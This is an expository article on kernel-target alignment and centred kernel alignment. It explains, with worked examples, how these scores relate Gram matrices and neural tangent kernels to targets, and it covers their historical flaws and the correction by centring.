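# Kernel-target alignment and centred kernel alignment as measures of how hidden representations fit a target function

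## Representations, kernels and targets

Kernel-target alignment (KTA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how closely two tables of similarities match. One table holds the similarity a model assigns to each pair of inputs in a sample. The other holds the similarity of those inputs' labels or, in some uses of CKA, the similarity that another model assigns to the same pairs. Each score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors, with a mean subtracted first in CKA. KTA was introduced in 2001 to help choose a kernel for a learning algorithm. In recent years researchers have mostly applied the two scores to neural networks, to follow what happens inside them during training.

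A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a list of numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum of the last list. Suppose the task is to separate pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A weighted sum of a hidden layer's numbers can do this exactly when the layer places all the cats on one side of a flat boundary and all the dogs on the other. The scores are meant to assess whether the target, meaning the quantity to be predicted, is easy to read off from a hidden layer. "Easy" has several meanings here, and much of the dispute about the scores comes from switching between them.

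### Four inputs and their Gram matrix

A hidden layer's representation of an input x, written h(x), is the vector of activations the layer produces for x. A feature map is any rule that assigns a vector to each input, and a kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors. The Gram matrix is the table of kernel values for every pair of inputs in a sample.

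Take four inputs, A to D, and a hidden layer with two neurons. Let the activations be A = (2, 1), B = (2, −1), C = (−2, 1) and D = (−2, −1), the corners of a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. The entry for A and B is 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, and the others follow in the same way:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| C | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| D | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

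Rotating all four activation vectors by the same angle changes each neuron's activations but leaves every inner product unchanged. A Gram matrix therefore records the arrangement of the inputs but not the activations of individual neurons.

The left–right target assigns +1 to the two inputs on the right and −1 to the two on the left, so y = (1, 1, −1, −1). The target kernel is the matrix yyᵀ. Its entry for a pair of inputs is the product of their labels, so it is +1 where the labels agree and −1 where they differ. (With several classes, a matrix with one column per class replaces y.) Every entry of the Gram matrix above has the same sign as the matching entry of yyᵀ, though not the same size. The up–down target, (1, −1, 1, −1), fits less well because A and C share a label but have a similarity of −3.

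### Eigenvectors and the speed of learning

A Gram matrix K is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it can be written as a sum K = Σ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. The eigenvectors vᵢ are perpendicular and have length one. Each has one entry per input, so it is a pattern of values over the sample that could serve as a target. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the representation varies along that pattern. In the example, the left–right pattern has eigenvalue 16 (four inputs, each at distance 2 from the centre line) and the up–down pattern has eigenvalue 4. The other two eigenvalues are zero, because two neurons cannot produce more than two independent patterns. The diagonal target (1, −1, −1, 1), which groups A with D and B with C, is one of the patterns with eigenvalue zero.

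A linear readout is a linear predictor of the target, f(x) = w·h(x), fitted while the representation stays fixed. The weights w = (½, 0) fit the left–right target exactly and have squared length ¼. The weights w = (0, 1) fit the up–down target exactly and have squared length 1. No w works for the diagonal target. In general, a target along vᵢ needs weights of squared length ‖y‖²/λᵢ, so for a given ‖y‖, a smaller eigenvalue requires larger weights.

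Kernel ridge regression uses the readout that minimises the squared error plus a penalty ρ‖w‖² on the weights. Its predictions on the sample are K(K + ρI)⁻¹y, which can be computed from just the kernel and the labels. The regression multiplies the target's component along vᵢ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ). The penalty has little effect on directions with large eigenvalues because fitting them takes only small weights. With ρ = 4, the regression recovers 80 per cent of the left–right target, 50 per cent of the up–down target and none of the diagonal one.

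Gradient descent favours the same targets without an explicit penalty. If the kernel is fixed and the steps are very small, the predictions f on the sample obey df/dt = −K(f − y). In the eigenbasis of K, this equation separates, and the error along vᵢ shrinks as e^(−λᵢt). The error falls to one per cent of its initial value after 0.29 units of time for the left–right target and 1.15 for the up–down target, but it never shrinks for the diagonal target.

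Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived this law for very wide neural networks and tested it on MNIST handwritten digits. For a batch of 512 digits, the three largest eigenvalues of the kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 (scaled differently from those above). They then trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector. The wider networks followed the predicted exponential path more closely. The first eigenvalue, which corresponded to a nearly constant function, was so large because the kernel was not centred. CKA removes this effect.

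Real targets are mixtures of many eigenvectors, so the fit depends on how much of y lies along those with large eigenvalues. The numerator of the KTA formula, yᵀKy = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·y)², measures this by weighting each squared component of y by its eigenvalue. A component along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue takes longer to learn and, according to *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), also requires more examples and wider networks. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, state that a fixed kernel generalises better to new data when its eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues describe the target better.

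### Two kernels in one network

A network offers more than one feature map, and the literature on alignment uses two of them. The hidden-layer kernel takes the activations of layer ℓ as feature vectors:

k_ℓ(x, x′) = h_ℓ(x)·h_ℓ(x′).

The tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot and colleagues introduced, takes the gradient of the network's output f with respect to all its parameters θ:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ)·∇_θ f(x′; θ).

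The gradient gives how much the output would change if each parameter moved a little. A small training step on x′ therefore shifts the output on x in proportion to Θ(x, x′). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the tangent kernel as measuring "how similarly two training examples respond to an infinitesimal parameter update". The hidden-layer kernel describes how the layer currently arranges the inputs and what a readout could compute from them, while the tangent kernel describes how the output will change next if every layer is free to train. The law of exponential decay applies to the whole network only through the tangent kernel. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, therefore interpret each of this kernel's eigenvalues as a learning speed, which is local because the kernel may change at the next step.

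In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) write the tangent kernel as a sum over layers. Each term multiplies the similarity of two inputs' activations at one layer by the similarity of their backward gradients at the next. For the output weights, the gradient factor is 1, so that term is the kernel of the last hidden layer, but the other terms can be much larger.

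Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve exactly a model small enough to show this happening. It has one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity: f(x) = a(w·x), with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. If X is the data matrix with one input per row, the hidden-layer Gram matrix is XwwᵀXᵀ, and the tangent Gram matrix is

K = X(η_w a² I + η_a wwᵀ)Xᵀ,

where η_w and η_a are the learning rates of the two sets of weights. The second term is the hidden-layer kernel again. Suppose that a starts large and w small. Training then turns w until it points along the direction that generates the labels (or exactly against it, which makes no difference to the kernel), and the hidden-layer Gram matrix becomes a multiple of yyᵀ. Meanwhile the term in a² dominates the tangent kernel, which barely moves. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance in 100 dimensions, it follows from these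 formulas that the cosine with the target kernel climbs to 1 for the hidden-layer kernel and stays near 1/√100 = 0.1 for the tangent kernel. Someone tracking the one would report complete alignment, and someone tracking the other would report none worth mentioning.

A statement that "the kernel aligned with the labels" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kernel. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, compute CKA with the labels for both kernels, under separate names, and argue from experiments on two-layer networks that neither score reliably measures the amount of task-relevant structure. The word "feature" is similarly ambiguous. As *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) points out, interpretability researchers often use it to mean a direction in activation space, whereas theorists define features and feature learning by the tangent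 kernel.

### Lazy and rich training

If the tangent kernel did not change during training, the theory of fixed kernels would be enough. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width, given their way of scaling the weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training and showed that it can occur without large width. If a network's output is zero at the start and is multiplied by a large factor α, the parameters need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit the labels, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. The network therefore behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point, and so like a fixed kernel.

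Training that changes the kernels substantially is called rich training, or feature learning. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the scale of the initial weights moves a model between the kernel and rich regimes. The difference is one of degree. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures it by the change in the tangent kernel relative to its initial size, and Kunin and colleagues measure it by one minus the cosine between the tangent kernels at two times. Neither measure depends on the target, so a kernel can change a lot by either one without getting any closer to yyᵀ.

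Practical networks often train far from the lazy limit, and there is evidence that this helps them. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition lost so much accuracy when forced into the lazy regime that they did no better than some classical linear methods. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd digits from even ones, and compared it with gradient descent using the network's initial tangent kernel, held fixed. The network reduced its training loss much faster. Its kernel had grown during training, which acts like a higher learning rate, so they scaled the fixed kernel up to the final size. Training with the fixed kernel was still slower, which leaves the change in the kernel's structure as the explanation. A rich network may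 also need fewer labels. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, expect the largest savings where the initial kernel fits the task badly. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), models trained more lazily needed more data to learn to judge whether two symbols were the same.

Whether lazy training also freezes the hidden layers is less settled than the usual descriptions suggest. In the single-neuron model, the hidden layer turns completely while the tangent kernel stays constant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) disputes that hidden layers freeze in wide networks too. In a network with two hidden layers trained on a text corpus, the last hidden layer's activation vector moved by 4.9 on average at a width of 10,000 and by 10.6 at a width of 30,000, although the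 largest change in any single neuron averaged only 0.10 and 0.14. But these are absolute distances. A vector with three times as many entries is normally longer to begin with, and a cosine responds only to change relative to that length, so the figures do not establish that an alignment score would have changed.

### Senses of "useful"

A representation may be called useful for a target because gradient descent learns the target from it quickly, or because a linear readout fitted on many labels is accurate. "Useful" can also mean that a readout generalises from only a few labels, or that one works for a different target (transfer).

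Some of these already differ in the four-input example. The up–down target has a perfect readout, but gradient descent takes four times as long to learn it as to learn the left–right target. With few labels, predictions can also be less accurate for the up–down target. Suppose only A and D have labels, +1 and −1. Both targets agree with these labels, so the data do not distinguish between them. The readout with the smallest weights that fits the labels is w = (0.4, 0.2), which predicts 0.6 for B and −0.6 for C. Both signs are correct if the true target is left–right and wrong if it is up–down. Labelling B and C as well would correct the error without changing the representation.

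A network can also learn the wrong feature quickly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies shortcut features, cues that happen to correlate with the label in the training data, with the eigenfunctions that a network learns first. Nam and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing a code for the correct digit into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image and a code for a random digit into each test image. A rich network, in which all layers were trained, relied on the code and generalised poorly. A lazy network, in which only the last layer was trained, used the whole image and did better. The code and the digit always match in the training images, so they have the same target kernel, and comparing a representation with that kernel cannot show which of the two it encodes.

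To test transfer, Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 at different degrees of richness, then froze each network and fitted a linear readout for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at first and then fell sharply at the richest settings.

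## Kernel-target alignment, introduced in 2001 to choose a kernel

Training shapes the kernel of a neural network, but people using kernel methods in 2001 usually had to supply the kernel themselves. The support vector machine (SVM), the best known of these methods, takes a kernel and labelled examples and looks for the flat boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin in the kernel's feature space. The algorithm is the same for every problem, so anything specific to the problem has to enter through the kernel.

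In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed a score for judging a kernel before training anything with it. The score needs only the Gram matrix and the training labels. They also wanted to predict whether a combination of two kernels would be better than its components. The more obvious way to choose a kernel is to train a classifier with each candidate and compare the results on held-out examples. Bousquet and Herrmann point out in *On the Complexity of Learning the Kernel Matrix* that this takes extra data and works for only a small number of adjustable parameters.

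### The score as a cosine

For labels of +1 and −1, the ideal kernel would be k(x, x′) = y(x)y(x′). Computing it for unlabelled inputs would require already having solved the classification problem. On the training sample, however, the labels are known and its Gram matrix is the target kernel yyᵀ, so one can measure how close a candidate kernel's Gram matrix K is to it.

To treat two matrices as long vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. This gives the Frobenius inner product ⟨K, K′⟩_F, and the Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. KTA is the cosine that follows from these definitions:

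KTA(K, y) = ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩_F / (‖K‖_F ‖yyᵀ‖_F) = yᵀKy / (‖K‖_F ‖y‖²).

With m inputs and labels of ±1, ‖y‖² equals m. Multiplying the kernel by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged. KTA is a cosine, so it is at most 1, and it is never negative because a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes yᵀKy at least 0. It equals 1 only when K is a positive multiple of yyᵀ, meaning that the feature map sends all inputs of one class to a single point and all inputs of the other to the negative of that point.

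An example is the rectangle of four inputs from the previous section, with the left–right target y = (1, 1, −1, −1). yᵀKy is the sum of the entries of K for pairs with equal labels minus the sum for pairs with different labels. The two same-class blocks each sum to 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16, and the two mixed blocks each sum to −16, so yᵀKy = 32 − (−32) = 64. The squared entries in each row of K sum to 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68, so ‖K‖_F = √(4 × 68) = √272 ≈ 16.5. The score is 64 / (16.5 × 4) ≈ 0.97.

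The kernel fits poorly if the rectangle is instead twice as high as it is wide, with A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). A and B share a label but now have a similarity of −3, while A and C have different labels and a similarity of +3. The same-class blocks contribute 5 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 4 each and the mixed blocks another 8 in total, so yᵀKy = 16. The entries of K have the same sizes as before, so its norm is unchanged and the score drops to 0.24.

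Yet the second kernel also has a perfect linear readout, because the first coordinate is the label. The alignment falls from 0.97 to 0.24 only because the label now varies along the short side of the rectangle.

### The score in terms of eigenvalues

The decomposition K = Σ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ shows where such differences come from. Let cᵢ = (vᵢ·y)²/‖y‖² be the squared cosine between the labels and the i-th eigenvector. These squared cosines add up to 1, so cᵢ is the share of the target that lies along vᵢ. Since yᵀKy = ‖y‖² Σ λᵢcᵢ and ‖K‖_F² = Σ λᵢ²,

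KTA(K, y) = Σ λᵢcᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ²).

The numerator, yᵀKy, is largest when the whole target lies on the top eigenvector of K. If gradient descent with a fixed kernel starts from predictions of zero, yᵀKy is also the rate at which half the squared error initially falls. Kernel ridge regression also tends to generalise better when the target lies on the top eigenvectors, according to *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026).

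The denominator does not depend on the labels, so variance in directions unrelated to the target lowers KTA. For example, with 100 inputs, the target may lie exactly on the top eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is 10. KTA is then 10/√199 ≈ 0.71 if the other 99 eigenvalues are all 1, but 10/√991 ≈ 0.32 if they are all 3. KTA can also be low when a linear readout is exact on the sample. If a kernel has k equal eigenvalues, the rest are zero, and the target lies within those k directions, the readout is exact but KTA is 1/√k, or 0.2 for k = 25. A high score therefore requires a low effective rank, meaning that few directions carry most of the kernel's variance, as well as a target that lies along those directions.

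For the same reason, no target can score above λ_max/‖K‖_F, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K, and this ceiling can be computed without labels. In a companion paper, *Spectral Kernel Methods for Clustering*, Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and Kandola describe a kernel with a high absolute alignment as "committed to a specific dichotomy", meaning one particular split of the data in two. They tried to recover that split without labels by computing the top eigenvector and cutting its entries at the threshold that gave the highest alignment. With a linear kernel on the Breast Cancer data, after normalising and centring the feature vectors, the split agreed with the true classes for 97.29 per cent of the inputs. The figure was 79.65 per cent with a Gaussian kernel on the same data, and 71.37 per cent with a linear kernel on the Ionosphere data. They also suggest tuning a kernel's parameters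 to raise the ceiling. This is risky because it makes the kernel more committed to a split without checking that the split is the wanted one.

At the other extreme is a kernel that treats every input as similar to itself and to nothing else, so that K is the identity matrix. All its eigenvalues are equal, and every target scores 1/√m. For four inputs this is 0.5, about twice the score of the tall rectangle, although the identity kernel contains no information about any new input. (The whole score comes from the diagonal of the matrix, whose influence fades as the sample grows.)

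How strongly the spread of the eigenvalues should lower the score is a convention. *Spectral Reach* (2026) studies a close relative of KTA for tangent kernels, with the gradient of the loss in place of y and the trace Σ λᵢ as the divisor instead of the Frobenius norm. Changing the divisor in this way multiplies the score by ‖K‖_F / Σ λᵢ, which ranges from 1/√m for a flat spectrum to 1 for a spectrum with a single non-zero eigenvalue. For the wide rectangle, the trace version gives 16/20 = 0.8, against 0.97 for KTA. With k equal eigenvalues it gives 1/k, against 1/√k for KTA, so it falls faster as the variance spreads out. Dividing by the operator norm λ_max would give 1 in that case for any k.

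The choice of norm can change how an alignment curve is interpreted. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) compares the three norms on networks whose loss stays on a plateau before it drops, and reports that alignment during the plateau is quite sensitive to the choice. Alignment grew before the drop when measured with the trace (there called the nuclear norm), but sometimes dipped with the Frobenius or operator norm. The trace version gave "the best results" in practice, but the expected growth is weaker evidence if the norm was chosen because it shows that growth.

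The same difficulty arises in the score's original use, comparing kernels for a classifier. *Quantum-Hybrid Support Vector Machines for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies the 2001 formula to kernels computed with quantum circuits and to ordinary ones, and treats a sufficiently large lead in KTA as a sign of a likely "quantum advantage". Such a lead could arise because the target aligns better with the leading eigenvectors, or just because the spectrum is more concentrated. These two explanations are easy to distinguish by examining λᵢ and cᵢ separately, but KTA combines them into a single number.

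### Two guarantees, one of them faulty

A score computed on a sample is of use only if another sample would give about the same value. Cristianini and colleagues addressed this with a concentration theorem for kernels whose feature vectors have length 1. Consider the two averages that make up the score, the mean of yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) and the mean of k(xᵢ, xⱼ)². Swapping one example for another affects only one row and one column of the Gram matrix, so it moves either average by at most 4/m. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that a quantity which no single example can move much will rarely stray far from its expected value. The theorem then puts the sample alignment Â within

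ε = C(S)√(8 ln(2/δ)/m)

of a fixed value A(y), with probability at least 1 − δ, where C(S) is a factor that depends on the sample.

The margin shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√m, but is still wide at 500 examples. With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.24 before multiplication by C(S). This value is larger than any improvement in alignment that the paper later reports. A(y) is the ratio of two expected values over samples of size m and differs slightly from the alignment over the whole distribution of inputs.

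The theorem applies to a kernel chosen without looking at the sample. Picking the best of N candidate kernels requires a larger margin, but the margin grows only with the logarithm of N. An infinite family would require a more elaborate proof, which Cristianini and colleagues did not give, although they noted that their own algorithm selects from such a family.

The second guarantee was supposed to link alignment to classification error. It concerns the Parzen window classifier, which involves no fitting at all. To classify x, one adds up the labels of the examples, each multiplied by the example's similarity to x, and takes the sign of the total. In the idealised version an average over the whole distribution replaces the sum: f(x) = E[y′k(x′, x)]. The claimed bound on its error is

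error ≤ 1 − Â + ε + 1/(m√Â₂),

where Â₂ is the mean squared entry of the Gram matrix. Apart from the last two terms, which are small for large samples, an alignment of 0.9 would thus guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent.

The argument for the bound starts by dividing f by the root-mean-square value of the kernel, so that the average of y·f(x) over all inputs equals the alignment. Correctly classified inputs add to this average and misclassified inputs subtract from it. If no input could add more than 1, the average could not exceed the fraction of inputs classified correctly, and the bound would follow.

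But an input can add more than 1. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, pointed out that the proof tacitly assumes that no input is more similar to the rest, in the root-mean-square sense, than inputs are on average. This holds only in the trivial case where all inputs are equally similar to the rest. They proved a corrected version for centred kernels, with an extra factor that weakens the result.

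Even as first stated, the bound improved on random guessing only when the alignment exceeded 0.5, but the highest test alignment with a linear kernel in the 2001 experiments was 0.257.

### Raising the score by reweighting eigenvectors

Alignment can also guide the construction of new kernels. Suppose that two kernels each have four nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1, and share two eigenvectors, one of which is the target's direction. Each kernel has an alignment of 0.5 with the target and 0.5 with the other kernel. Their sum has a higher alignment with the target, 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, because adding them doubles the component along the target but less than doubles the overall norm. Adding two kernels that were completely aligned with each other would not improve their alignment with the target.

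Cristianini and colleagues applied this idea to the rank-one matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of K. Each of these matrices is itself a kernel matrix. They kept the eigenvectors and replaced the eigenvalues with new weights αᵢ, chosen to maximise the alignment with the labels. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that αᵢ should be proportional to (vᵢ·y)², so each eigenvector's weight depends on its overlap with the labels and not on its original eigenvalue.

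The setting was transductive, meaning that the inputs to be classified are already at hand and only their labels are missing. One can therefore compute the eigenvectors from all the inputs, measure the overlaps on the labelled ones, and check the alignment of the new matrix on the others. They did this with a linear kernel on two standard data sets, Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, and averaged over 20 random splits. The arrows run from the original kernel to the reweighted one:

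| Data set | Share of inputs with labels | Training alignment | Test alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 80% | 0.076 → 0.228 | 0.092 → 0.219 |
| Breast Cancer | 50% | 0.075 → 0.242 | 0.084 → 0.181 |
| Breast Cancer | 20% | 0.072 → 0.273 | 0.081 → 0.034 |
| Ionosphere | 80% | 0.207 → 0.240 | 0.240 → 0.257 |
| Ionosphere | 50% | 0.210 → 0.257 | 0.216 → 0.202 |
| Ionosphere | 20% | 0.227 → 0.326 | 0.210 → 0.118 |

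With 80 per cent of the labels, the method worked well on Breast Cancer, where test alignment more than doubled and ended up close to training alignment. On Ionosphere, the gain of 0.017 was small compared with the standard deviations across splits, which were 0.083 before the reweighting and 0.059 after it. Cristianini and colleagues called the Ionosphere results less conclusive.

On both data sets, the rows with fewer labels show higher training alignment after reweighting and lower test alignment. Choosing among the three Breast Cancer kernels by training alignment would select the one that scored 0.273, but its test alignment of 0.034 is lower than that of the kernel before any adaptation. This happens because every overlap is an estimate. Even an eigenvector unrelated to the target will overlap somewhat with a handful of labels by chance, and the method gives it weight for that overlap.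 These chance overlaps are larger when there are fewer labels, so reweighting raises alignment more on the labelled inputs, but the gain from them does not carry over to the other inputs.

For the original kernel, by contrast, training and test alignment stayed fairly close even with 20 per cent of the labels (0.072 and 0.081 on Breast Cancer). The concentration theorem covers this case because the labels played no part in choosing the kernel. Alignment computed on the training labels is therefore a fair estimate for a kernel fixed beforehand, but is badly inflated for a kernel fitted to those labels. Kandola, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2002) concluded in *Optimizing Kernel Alignment over Combinations of Kernel* that the optimisation needs regularisation, a penalty or constraint that limits the fitting, for the gain in alignment to carry over to test data.

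The aim was to lower classification error, and the results were mixed. Cristianini and colleagues report that the Parzen window classifier performed better when alignment was larger. For an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on Breast Cancer, the reweighting brought only a "very slight improvement" in test error, with either 80 or 50 per cent of the labels. Bousquet and Herrmann objected that alignment is easy to compute and optimise but "has no direct connection to the generalization error". They compared ways of mixing several fixed kernels. On Breast Cancer, the mixture with the highest alignment had a test error of 3.8 per cent, only slightly worse than the 3.3 per cent of a mixture chosen for its margin. On the Sonar data, the highest-alignment mixture had an error of 24.4 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for the margin-based mixture and 18.8 per cent for a single polynomial kernel.

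Their other experiment suggests that the problem with reweighting is not specific to alignment. They too kept the eigenvectors fixed and tuned all the eigenvalues, but to maximise the margin. The test error on Breast Cancer was 30.8 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent when they required the eigenvalues to keep their original order. They calculated that freeing the eigenvalues makes the set of possible classifiers only slightly more complex, so complexity alone could not explain the overfitting. They suspected that the tuning destroys the kernel's built-in assumption that similar inputs have similar labels. In a test with two well-separated clouds of points on a line, a Gaussian kernel worked well, but the same kernel with freely tuned eigenvalues produced arbitrary jumps in the middle of the clouds. The jumps disappeared when the order of the eigenvalues stayed fixed.

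A trained network is more like the reweighted kernel than the original one, because training fits its hidden layers to the labels and can change the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. So its alignment on the training inputs may be high for the same reason as the 0.273. It therefore matters that *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* computes KTA on held-out inputs, for both hidden-layer and tangent kernels.

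## Centring, and what a high or low score implies, 2002 to 2012

Moving the origin of the feature space changes KTA but not the accuracy of most linear classifiers. Adding the same vector c to every feature vector changes their inner products and therefore the score. A linear readout normally includes an intercept, f(x) = w·h(x) + b, as every readout in this section does. The shift adds the constant w·c to the readout's output, which changing b can cancel.

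Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms*, illustrated the consequences with just two points. A share α of the inputs lies at (−1, 0) and has the label −1, and the rest lies at (1, 0) and has the label +1. The kernel is k(x, x′) = x·x′ + 1, which amounts to giving every input a third coordinate equal to 1. Its value is 2 for two inputs of the same class and 0 for two inputs of different classes. A random pair belongs to the same class with probability α² + (1 − α)², so the mean of yy′k is 2(α² + (1 − α)²) and the root-mean-square of k is 2√(α² + (1 − α)²). Dividing one by the other gives

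KTA = √(α² + (1 − α)²).

The first coordinate equals the label for every value of α, so a perfect readout always exists, but KTA is only 0.707 when the classes are balanced. It rises to 0.91 when one class makes up 10 per cent of the inputs, and it approaches 1 as that class disappears, even though there is then nothing left to learn.

Meilă, in *Data Centering in Feature Space*, had already worked out in 2003 what happens when the shift is very large. Every entry of the Gram matrix is then close to ‖c‖², and KTA tends to ((m₊ − m₋)/m)², where m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of inputs in the two classes. This limit is 0 for balanced classes, but 0.82 when one class has 20 times as many inputs as the other. In Meilă's experiment with such lopsided classes, the shifted data had the highest alignment and centring reduced it drastically, although the SVM trained on the centred data was essentially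 the same as the one trained on the original data. (Extreme shifts did harm some classifiers, but for numerical reasons: the entries of the Gram matrix became almost equal.)

Nguyen and Ho, in *Kernel Matrix Evaluation*, varied the position of the data while keeping the task equally difficult. They drew 500 points from each of two round clouds, one per class, with centres at distance 1 from the origin and between 30 and 180 degrees apart. The clouds' width was always half the distance between their centres, so the data sets differed only by a shift, a rotation and a change of scale. An SVM's error stayed about the same, while KTA ranged from 0.064 to 0.605.

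They also showed that a kernel with no negative values cannot score above √(m₊² + m₋²)/m, which is 0.707 for balanced classes. The two-point kernel reaches this limit. Gaussian kernels, which are very common in SVMs, are always positive, so they have the same limit. On eight standard data sets, Nguyen and Ho compared a Gaussian kernel with a linear, a polynomial and a hyperbolic-tangent kernel. The Gaussian kernel had approximately the lowest error on seven of them, but it also had the lowest KTA on seven. *An efficient kernel matrix evaluation measure* (Nguyen and Ho, 2008) repeated the comparison on nine data sets. KTA gave the kernel with the lowest error an average rank of 3.00 out of 4, while random ranking would give 2.5.

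### Subtracting the mean feature vector

Several groups tried to correct the score before 2010. Pothin and Richard, in *Optimizing kernel alignment by data translation in feature space*, searched for the shift of the data that maximises alignment. Kandola and Shawe-Taylor (2003), in *Refining Kernels for Regression and Uneven Classification Problems*, changed the target instead. Nguyen and Ho report that, for uneven classes, they replaced the labels +1 and −1 with 1/m₊ and −1/m₋. These values sum to zero over the sample and are proportional to the original labels minus their mean. The modified score therefore centres the labels but leaves the kernel's norm uncentred.

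Centred alignment, as Cortes and colleagues defined it, centres both. On a sample of m inputs, one subtracts the average feature vector from each feature vector. The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/m, where 1 is a vector of ones, does this when it multiplies the table of feature vectors, so the new Gram matrix is HKH. Its entries are

(HKH)ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all entries),

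which means that one can centre a kernel without knowing its feature vectors. CKA is the cosine between two Gram matrices treated in this way:

CKA(K, K′) = ⟨HKH, HK′H⟩_F / (‖HKH‖_F ‖HK′H‖_F).

Centring a matrix twice has the same effect as centring it once (H² = H), so the numerator is the same whether one or both matrices are centred. The norms in the denominator require both to be centred. The numerator alone is proportional to the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.

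Take four inputs from the two-point example, three with the label +1 and one with the label −1. KTA is √(1/16 + 9/16) ≈ 0.79. The mean feature vector is (½, 0, 1), and subtracting it leaves ½ in the first coordinate for the three inputs, −3/2 for the fourth, and zeros elsewhere. The labels also have mean ½, and subtracting it gives the same four numbers, so the centred score is 1. It is 1 for every α strictly between 0 and 1. (With only one class, all the centred labels are zero and the score is undefined.)

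Centring also corrects the score in two extreme cases that Nguyen and Ho constructed. If the feature map sends each class to a single point, KTA can take any value from ((m₊ − m₋)/m)² to 1, depending on the angle between the two points. If it sends half of each class to one point and half to the other, which makes the classes indistinguishable, KTA can take any value from 0 to ((m₊ − m₋)/m)². The centred score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

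Subtracting the average kernel value from every entry of the Gram matrix would turn the score into an ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists of similarities. Cortes and colleagues rejected this because it has no direct bearing on linear predictions in the feature space. Suppose a single neuron's activation is 3 for one class and 1 for the other, and the classes are balanced. The kernel values are then 9 and 1 within the classes and 3 between them. KTA is 0.2, and the correlation coefficient is only 0.33. Subtracting the mean activation of 2 instead gives activations of +1 and −1, which raises the score to 1.

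The correlation coefficient does not fully remove the effect of the mean feature vector μ. If each feature vector is μ plus a deviation d(x), the kernel is d(x)·d(x′) + μ·d(x) + μ·d(x′) + ‖μ‖². Subtracting the average kernel value removes only the last term. The two middle terms still depend on μ, even though a readout can cancel the effect of μ by changing its intercept.

### Correlation between alignment and accuracy

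Cortes and colleagues tested whether centring makes the score a better guide to performance. On each of five data sets, they measured the accuracy of a set of Gaussian kernels and correlated it with the kernels' alignment. Kinematics and Ionosphere were regression tasks, the others classification tasks:

| Data set | Correlation with centred score | Correlation with uncentred score |
|---|---|---|
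| Kinematics | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spambase | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Splice | 0.95 | −0.45 |

On Splice, choosing the kernel with the higher uncentred alignment would tend to pick the less accurate one. Centring also helped on Kinematics, but it made almost no difference on the other three data sets. Each comparison used only six to eight kernels, which differed only in width. The correlations therefore support using the centred score to choose a width, but they are weak evidence that it can compare kernels of different types, as Nguyen and Ho had tried to do with KTA.

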